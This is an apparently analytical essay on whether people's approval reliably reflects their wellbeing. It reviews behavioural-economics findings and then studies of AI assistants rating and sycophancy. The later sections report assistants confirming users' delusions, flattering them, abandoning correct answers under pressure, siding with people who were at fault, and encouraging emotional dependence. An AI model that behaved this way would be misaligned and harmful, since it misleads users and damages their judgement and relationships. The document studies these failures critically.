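Share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

Share choosing it when something else is = 0.83N

The students behaved as if 17% of them kept whatever they started with and the other 83% chose as they would have without a status quo. The equations would fit equally well if every student were slightly drawn to the status quo, and we can't tell which is right because nobody answered the same question twice. Either way, the share of students choosing an option is about 17 percentage points higher when it is the status quo than when it is an alternative to it.

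The gap between students who started in reality and those who started on the experience machine was about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. An ordinary status quo effect of 17 points would fit these results, so we can explain them without supposing that people are unusually confused about science fiction.

The students were answering unpaid, hypothetical questions, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Every year, members of a large American pension scheme for teachers could change at no cost how they divided their contributions between bonds and shares, but only 28 per cent of those surveyed had ever done so. At Harvard, half of the employees aged 52 to 61 who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with a quarter of new enrollees of the same age.

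The Harvard employees may have had a good reason to stay with Blue Cross, which let them choose their own doctor. When it introduced a cheaper plan that also let them choose, 466 members moved to it within a year. This suggests that some of them were attached to their doctors and willing to switch plans.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with two groups of online workers, 311 and 316 people, and registered their plans in advance. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They found the bias again when people divided a road safety budget, invested the inheritance or chose between jobs at different colleges.

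The replication showed little sign of status quo bias when people chose the colour of a new car. In the original study, 53 per cent of students chose red when they had already ordered a red car, compared with 15 per cent when they had ordered another colour. Being the status quo significantly helped none of the four colours in the replication's first group, and only two in the second.

This failure matters because the car question comes closest to changing only the frame. A buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what the result will be. Someone who changes colleges may reasonably expect costs that the question leaves out, such as leaving friends behind, and someone who leaves a safety budget alone may assume that the agency had reasons for it. It is harder to explain the inheritance result this way, since the question's wording specifies that switching costs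 are insignificant. Responses to that question did show the bias, though less strongly than responses to the job and budget questions.

Defaults can also strongly affect serious choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on organ donation, in which 82 per cent of people agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42 per cent when it was not. When people had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed, which suggests that the default against donation was the one distorting people's answers.

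### How far do nudges move people?

Researchers disagree about how well defaults and other nudges work. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. This average could be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that find none. After correcting for this bias, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) put the average at 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*.

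For nudges that change the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults, their correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range was 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. The category also combines very different studies. A copy of the data on R-universe lists an experiment on the shape of drinking glasses as a study of defaults, though that experiment has little to do with pension enrolment.

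Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction depends on an assumption about how the true effects are distributed. About 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred near zero, about half should be negative, so the model implies that researchers have left many negative results unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, in which case hardly any negative results are missing. The published estimates fit both explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' own model, the effects vary widely, and those in the expected direction average 0.26.

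Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that the average of such different studies is meaningless anyway. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation is an important issue. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected a narrower set of studies for publication bias and again found no evidence of an effect. František Bartoš worked on both papers, so they aren't entirely independent.

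Evidence that nudges are weak would help anyone who wants to rely on endorsement. If a default hardly changes what people choose, most of them would have made the same choice under a different default, and their approval meets the frame condition. But both sides of the dispute accept that the effects vary, so a developer would have to test the particular choice she cares about.

### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

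A starting point can also influence how much people think something is worth. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students played a water commissioner dividing supplies between a town and its farmers during a drought. On average, students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. About a quarter of the difference between the starting points carried over into their answers.

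Following the previous commissioner wasn't necessarily a mistake, because he might have known something. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, therefore used numbers that carried no information. They asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that price for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16.

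Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this combination coherent arbitrariness. People can rank two things sensibly even though an accident determines how much they think either is worth. Anyone who looked only at the students' later answers would see what Ariely and colleagues call an "illusion of order".

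This is partly reassuring about preference models, which learn from comparisons, because a user may reliably recognise the better of two replies. But asking whether Ines should spend her evenings with an AI companion at all is more like asking what the keyboard is worth, and we could not answer that from even a thousand consistent comparisons between replies.

Anchors can continue to affect people's judgments even after they have experienced what they are judging. In another experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played students an unpleasant noise through headphones and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear more of it. Students who had first considered a price of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for more money to listen for longer, and the gap between them persisted as they heard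 the noise repeatedly.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, argues that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, the researchers asked some students whether they would pay two dollars to hear a professor recite poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them two dollars. They then announced that the reading would be free. About 35 per cent of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of the second.

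Later studies of anchoring have reported weaker or less consistent effects. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchors reliably influence guesses about facts, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues cite one successful replication of the social security experiment and two papers that challenge it. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies, *Anchoring in economics*, found a moderate effect on what people would pay or accept, smaller than in the early reports. Paying participants for their decisions made no discernible difference.

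Maniadis also found larger effects when the anchor was not random. People may treat a number somebody chose as a hint about what a thing is worth, and they may be right to. Random anchors are more damaging to endorsement, because nobody can defend following them, but their effects seem to be weaker.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall have shown that a person's explanation of why she approves of something may be less reason to trust her approval than it seems. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

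People noticed straight away on only 13 per cent of these rounds. Including those who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to about 26 per cent. The rest usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

People don't care much about strangers' faces, so the researchers tried other choices. In a supermarket, they let 180 shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, secretly swapped the one each shopper preferred for the other, and asked the shopper to try the supposed favorite again and explain the choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

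Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral claims. Hidden strips of paper on the form then reversed the meaning of two statements they had answered. When people read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally marked. In a later study of political attitudes, some of the changes in view produced this way persisted a week later.

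People can detect more of the switches with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, a trained interviewer guided some participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice. Those participants then noticed 80 per cent of the switches.

These experiments show that people can sincerely and fluently explain their approval with reasons they came up with only afterwards. We should therefore be cautious about the reasons Weijers's students gave for refusing Nozick's machine, and about a user who says exactly why she likes an AI companion. The experiments don't show that people have no real preferences. Someone who trusts the form may assume that she misread the question the first time, and nobody has tried the trick with the choice of a spouse or a career.

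### Attitudes before and after a change

For *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed people just before and just after three political changes took effect. They had no choice about whether the changes would happen. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she asked 29 people in San Francisco about a ban on plastic water bottles the day before it began, and 50 people during the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably.

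In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios began, and 121 two days after. All had already reported how often they smoked in those places. When asked to recall this, the smokers surveyed before the ban gave about the same frequency as they had originally, but those surveyed afterwards gave a lower one. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the ban would feel like a smaller loss.

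Finally, she surveyed the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January and during the three days after Donald Trump took office. Between the last two surveys, nearly twice as many people became more positive about him as became more negative.

One explanation is that these changes turned out better than people expected. Laurin replies, in the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, that attitudes to Trump improved even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him. This is a good reply but not conclusive, since choice blindness gives us reason to doubt what people say about why their views have changed. The timing is better evidence, because people could not have learned much about living under a new president in three days.

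The San Francisco study compares two small, separate groups, and the people who answered after the ban may have viewed it more favorably from the start. The study of Trump avoids this problem by following the same people, but it has no comparison group, so something else in the news that week might explain the shift. Laurin's results suggest that something like adaptive preferences, which philosophers usually describe as forming over years, can begin to form within days.

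People don't accept everything that happens to them. In the two experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, people viewed a restriction more favourably when it was certain to take effect, but less favourably when they thought it might not. The review *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* reports that support for smoking bans generally rose after governments introduced them, especially among smokers, while support for some restrictions on alcohol declined. *Public acceptability of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* reports that support for Britain's tax on sugary drinks stayed at 68 to 70 per cent from just before it began until 2019, though many people may have thought the tax was in force before it was.

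Where support does rise over months or years, it may be because people have learned what the policy is like. The review *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity* describes school staff whose support for a food policy rose from 77 to 83 per cent between 2008 and 2016. They had eight years to judge the policy and may have concluded that it worked.

### When choice and happiness agree

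All of these experiments were designed to make approval go wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often it goes right. Economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied this question more directly in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They showed 2,699 people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives. The respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, adults in a national telephone survey, and students at Cornell.

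One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year with reasonable hours and seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep. Across all the pairs of options, people's choices matched their predictions about their own wellbeing 83 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the mismatches may have come from careless answers, but many followed a pattern. In the question about jobs, for example, more people said they would take the higher salary than said it would make them happier. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of what people said they would choose, but they also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

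The meaning of these gaps depends on your theory of wellbeing. A hedonist will say that someone who takes the better-paid job despite predicting that she would be happier in the other one is choosing a worse life for herself. An objective-list theorist can say that purpose and control are also good for her, so her choice may reflect her wellbeing better than her prediction about happiness. Both could agree that someone who gives up happiness for her family may be making a sacrifice.

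The questions were hypothetical, but the same four economists later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just made a real decision by ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students gave different weights to features such as prestige when they ranked the hospitals than when they predicted how happy they would be there. Their predictions of life satisfaction came closer to their rankings than their predictions of day-to-day happiness did.

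In both studies, the same people made the choice and the prediction, so a single mistake could affect both answers. If Ines wrongly believes that a companion will make her less lonely, she will choose it and also predict that it will make her happier. Her two answers will agree even though both are wrong.

### Four weeks without Facebook

To avoid this problem, you can compare how people feel after getting what they chose with how others feel after getting something else. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow (2020) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then took the 61 per cent who had asked for less than $102, paid a random selection of them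 to deactivate, and used the rest as a comparison group.

The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and reported being slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed than the comparison group. The improvement averaged 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. A typical user had therefore asked for a substantial payment to give up something that was making her slightly less happy.

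That does not prove her price was a mistake. People who deactivated also knew less about the news, and a user might reasonably want to stay informed even if it depressed her. The participants knew which group they were in, so some might have reported feeling better because they expected to. The trial also left out the users who would have demanded the most money, and they may have had more to lose. But in a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues also found an improvement, of 0.06 standard deviations, after six weeks without Facebook.

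After the four weeks, about 80 per cent of those who had deactivated said doing so had been good for them. They went on to use Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, and the payment they wanted for another four weeks away was up to 14 per cent lower. Their opinion of Facebook had moved slightly towards what the measurements showed. Laurin might suspect that they came to approve of the month just because they had already spent it offline. The comparison group makes that less likely to be the full explanation, but the measures of wellbeing were also self-reports, so a wish to approve of the month could have influenced them too.

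### Signs that approval tracks wellbeing

These studies suggest several things a researcher could look for before trusting someone's approval:

| Sign | What it suggests | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| She has lived with both options | Her approval rests on knowledge of each | Partly. Time away from Facebook moved opinions towards measured wellbeing, but repeated experience did not remove an anchor |
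| Her answer stays the same when the frame changes | The frame is not producing her approval | Often, for stability alone |
| Her answer agrees with a separate measure of how her life is going | Her approval tracks wellbeing | Yes. Choices usually match predicted happiness, but the Facebook trial found a conflict |
| Her answer follows a random number or a default | Her approval tracks an anchor | Yes, with smaller or less consistent effects in later studies |
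| She warms to a change within days, having learned nothing new | She is adjusting to what has happened | Yes, in Laurin's field studies |
| She accepts and defends a switched answer | Her reasons may have come after her approval | Yes, for faces, jams, and moral and political opinions |
| The default matters only when she decides quickly | She is using the default as a shortcut | Yes, in *The Limits of Defaults*, where its advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer |

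Living with both options is useful only if the order doesn't determine which one people prefer. Suppose Ines spends a month without a companion and then a month with one. By the end, she may prefer the companion because it has become her status quo. A researcher could test this by recruiting many people like her and randomizing who gets the companion first. If most of them preferred whichever month came last, the order would be producing their approval. Status quo bias would be a much less likely explanation if most preferred the companion in either order.

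A separate measure of Ines's wellbeing also has to be independent enough of her opinion of the companion. Asking her whether she likes the companion and then whether she is happy may lead her to make the two answers consistent. It would be better to send her questions about her mood at random times, without mentioning the companion, and to count how often she sees friends. Hedonists and objective-list theorists would disagree about which matters more, but if both improved, they could agree that she was better off.

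Some people give the same answer however the question is framed, but none of these experiments checked whether they also benefit more from what they approve of. A trial like the one on Facebook could test this by asking each user to value her account in two different ways before anyone deactivates. If steady approval is a good guide to wellbeing, the users who valued Facebook highly both times should lose the most wellbeing when they leave it.

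## How users rate AI assistants and what the assistants do to them

In the American Facebook trial, users named a price for their accounts, and researchers measured how the users felt without Facebook. People judge AI assistants much more casually, by pressing a thumb icon or coming back the next day. Several research teams have compared these judgements with other evidence, such as what happened in the conversation, how often the assistant was right, and what the user planned to do next.

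### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values.

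Suppose a colleague cancels dinner with Ines, and she asks her AI companion about it. If it assures her that he is avoiding her, she may come to believe something false. If she asks whether he is a good person and adopts the answer, her judgement of him may not reflect her own values. And if the companion writes her reply and she sends it unchanged, she may say something she would never have chosen to.

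The team mostly measured the potential for such distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or what she did afterwards. They compare this potential to a doctor's. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how he understands his illness, so she could lead him badly astray, though most doctors don't.

To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model could rate every moderate case as severe and still meet it.

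Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Even low rates matter for products this popular. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

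The risk also depends heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Someone who talks to an assistant about being lonely may therefore encounter the problem much more often than a programmer does.

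When Claude encouraged false beliefs, it usually agreed with the user rather than inventing things. Some users suspected they were under surveillance or thought they were prophets. Claude told them their beliefs were "CONFIRMED", and they built further theories on its answers. In other conversations, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages with instructions about when to send them. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few pushed back.

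None of this measures wellbeing directly. A desire theorist has good reason to care whether people act on their own values, but a hedonist would ask how the conversations made them feel, which may depend on the delusion. A man who comes to believe that intelligence agencies are following him is probably miserable, while one who comes to believe that he is a prophet may be very happy, at least until he acts on it.

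### What earned a thumbs-up

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The researchers found the same pattern within every subject area, so the mix of topics can't fully explain it. The mix may still contribute, because people may judge technical help more harshly when they can see immediately that code doesn't run.

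The ratings diverged when a conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently acted against their own values, or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, gave far fewer. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

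The way the researchers identified cases would produce some of the difference in ratings between distorted actions and adopted beliefs. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which already sound like praise. A fairer comparison would identify both kinds of case without using anything the user said about the assistant. It may well still be true that people notice when an assistant leads them to act out of character, but not when it misleads them about the world. The satisfied believers do resemble Nozick's deceived husband, whose approval of his life depends on what he doesn't know.

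Actual distortion was rarer than the potential for it. In the December sample, signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of a distorted action in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets sending an email a week later has no particular reason to tell Claude. But the model that judged the conversations could not check the facts, so it presumably counted some true beliefs as false, such as a user's belief that their partner was lying to them.

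The raters also chose to leave ratings, and they may differ from users who didn't. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked or whether she would have preferred a more careful one. All the data come from one company's assistant, and other assistants behave differently and attract different people.

Over the year of ratings, the share of conversations with potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have had less to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

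### Does a preference model pick up the same taste?

A company that trains an assistant on approval usually does so through a preference model, so Sharma and colleagues tested one directly. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to settle a moral question for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which takes *N* of the replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. As *N* grows, the selected replies reflect more clearly what the preference model scores highly.

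Suppose that each reply to a prompt has probability *p* of being disempowering, independently of the others. The chance that the winning reply is disempowering then depends on the preference model's taste:

| Preference model | Chance that the winner is disempowering | If *p* = 0.4 and *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to disempowerment | p | 40% |
| Always avoids it where possible | p^N | 3% |
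| Always selects it where possible | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 87% |

The researchers' preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like the indifferent one. Using it to choose from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. This is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but the model still could not be relied on to remove such replies. It may also have favoured disempowering replies to some prompts and scored them lower on others, with the two effects cancelling out in the overall rate.

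The prompts were synthetic, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified two replies differently, even though they gave identical advice, because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A user might reasonably find such a phrase reassuring, but it would do little for her independence if she followed the advice anyway.

### The update that testers liked

The clearest case of a company acting on users' approval is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

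Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

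The company finished the rollout on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It blamed a combination of changes, including the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

User approval and expert judgement diverged in this case, but it doesn't provide an independent measure of how users fared. OpenAI published no figures for the trial users' ratings or for harm. In its first account, it said only that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress. A defender of ratings can also point out that the company monitored user feedback, among other signals, during the weekend after the release. OpenAI didn't explain how much that feedback contributed to its alarm, so users may have helped correct a mistake that other users' approval had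 encouraged.

The company has since promised to block a release over expert testers' concerns, even when user trials look good. That gives the testers more power over a product that about 500 million people were using every week. They were right about this update, but their sense of whether something feels off is also a form of approval or disapproval, and they don't depend on the product for company or advice.

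### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

People in an international survey mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people also like a truthful assistant when they talk to one. They compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an objective version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline version received no such instructions.

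On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions scored between 53 and 54 per cent. They differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer:

| Persona | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Discussions in which people lost confidence | Improvement in writing (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.337 |
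| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.285 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.316 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.239 |

In the first of two trials, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one persona. The objective persona scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

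People liked the two sycophantic personas about as much as the baseline, with no significant difference on any of these measures. The baseline was already very agreeable, which may be why instructing the model to flatter more didn't raise approval. Approval also didn't fall, even though the strongly sycophantic persona abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. A company that relied on these ratings would have missed a drop in accuracy of about 50 percentage points.

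But users had little chance to notice that drop in accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured it on benchmark questions, while their participants discussed matters on which reasonable people disagree. The trial therefore doesn't show that people will praise an assistant after seeing it get a fact wrong. The objective persona may also have sounded colder, and the design can't separate the effect of its disagreement from the effect of its tone.

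The discussions changed people's opinions about equally often whichever persona they talked to. The objective persona moved people slightly towards disagreeing with the policy statements, which doesn't mean it moved them towards the truth. It also seemed to make more people less sure of themselves. But with about 50 people per persona, the figures of 13.9 and 3.6 per cent come from only about 20 and five discussions respectively. The overall difference between the personas narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

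The second trial measured an outcome that could be judged better or worse. Another 198 people drafted two emails, received feedback from one of the personas and revised them. Writing improved a little in all four groups, and the final quality was nearly the same. The uncertainty ranges exclude differences from the baseline of more than about a fifth of a point. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with nine for the baseline, but their emails weren't noticeably better.

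A defender of ratings could fairly say that, for these emails, users of the objective persona put up with a less pleasant assistant and got nothing for it. The emails were complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which most people can already write. The trial doesn't show what happens when users need the assistant to catch a mistake. Naveed and Fain mention another study in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

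### Advice after a quarrel

An adviser who always agrees with you in a quarrel may do you more harm than one who doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the posters 51 per cent of the time on average.

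The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds.

In the real conflicts, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

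Yet people rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Training on users' approval would favour the version that left them less willing to make peace.

It is less certain whether this harmed them. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised or how their friendships turned out. Reddit users had already decided who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, for example if the other person had bullied them. Still, random assignment should have put about the same number of people at fault in each group, so the sycophantic AI probably talked at least some of them out of an apology they owed.

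The experiments also compared agreement with disapproval, without a neutral condition. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The gap may therefore come partly from flattery making people more stubborn and partly from criticism making them sorrier.

Tone doesn't explain these results. One experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. Just making a flattering assistant sound less friendly therefore seems unlikely to remove the problem. Participants trusted the advice less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

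### Political agreement that feels unbiased

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar preference among 3,285 people in three experiments on four political topics.

People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them and chose to use them when they could. After a short conversation with one, their views were more extreme and they were more certain of them, while people who talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them became less extreme and less certain. Here too, people's approval went along with a change in their views, but an extreme opinion may be correct, and a person can have good reasons to become more confident.

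The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result is harder to excuse because the higher self-ratings came from the conversations, not from real differences between people. Rathje and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so people who got a flattering one should have been no more intelligent or empathetic, on average, than the rest.

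The researchers also found that people's views became more extreme mainly because the chatbot presented facts from one side, while they enjoyed the chatbot because it validated them. This suggests that an assistant could be warm toward a person and still give her both sides of the argument, and that it might lose less approval than the results for the disagreeable chatbots imply.

### Liking, wanting and feeling better

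These trials mostly involved short conversations, but a companion like Ines's might talk to its user every day. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned people to versions of an AI that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much the AI behaved as if it wanted a bond with the user. The researchers created these versions with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

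The researchers distinguished liking, wanting and psychosocial health. Liking is how much someone enjoys a conversation, and wanting is how strongly they feel drawn to have another. The two often go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. Psychosocial health includes mood and loneliness, and the researchers could measure it without asking users what they thought of the AI.

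After a month, people showed signs of still wanting the AI, but regular use had not discernibly improved their psychosocial health. Sharma and colleagues report the same lack of long-term benefit in a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily took an AI's advice about their lives but were no better off for it. Acting on advice is a stronger endorsement than a thumbs-up, since people can lose time, money or a relationship by doing so.

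The lack of a discernible benefit does not amount to harm. People watch television and do crosswords without expecting to become healthier, and an objective-list theorist might count enjoyment as good in itself. The finding is more awkward for a company that advertises its companion as a remedy for loneliness. It also matters for the choice of training signal. A thumbs-up mainly records liking, whereas daily use may record wanting, and Kirk's team could not have learned from either whether the participants were less lonely.

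Many assistants still behave in ways that encourage attachment. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 messages based on real conversations. It checked each reply for behaviours that psychologists and safety specialists had helped identify as risky, including flattery, deference to doubtful claims and invented personal experiences. Across all the models, 54 per cent of the relevant checks found unprompted flattery, and 63 per cent found that the model had offered itself as a source of comfort or a substitute for human company.

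Some developers have reduced these behaviours quickly. Grok-3 failed 67.3 per cent of all the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8 per cent. Two models considered more capable, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, failed more often than Grok-4.7, so capability alone doesn't prevent these behaviours. Huang and colleagues judged the replies against their own design code, not against what happened to users. It would be useful to know whether people liked Grok less as it improved on these checks. If they did, its developer gave up some approval for something it considered more important.

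### What ratings get right

The studies above focus on situations where ratings are likely to fail, but ratings are often informative in everyday use. OpenAI defended its thumbs data even after withdrawing the update, pointing out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone who asks for a recipe without nuts and gets one with almonds knows that the answer is bad, and the company should take her rating into account.

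There is also evidence that people are not simply fooled when they prefer an AI's advice. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the most popular human replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice rated the replies without being told where they came from, and ranked both models above the humans. The gap widened when they considered which advice would do most good in the long run, whereas it should have narrowed if the models were only offering instant comfort.

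The raters were not the people who had asked for help, so the replies could not flatter them personally. This makes their ratings more independent than a user's, but the ratings are still opinions about the replies, and nobody checked whether the person who wrote the post became any more disciplined. Kumar and colleagues also put "experts" in inverted commas, because some of the raters may not technically have been experts.

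The same raters scored GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, many users publicly asked for GPT-4o back, citing its tone and personality. Some of them probably missed being flattered, but blinded raters also found GPT-4o's advice warmer and more likely to work, so the users may have noticed a real advantage.

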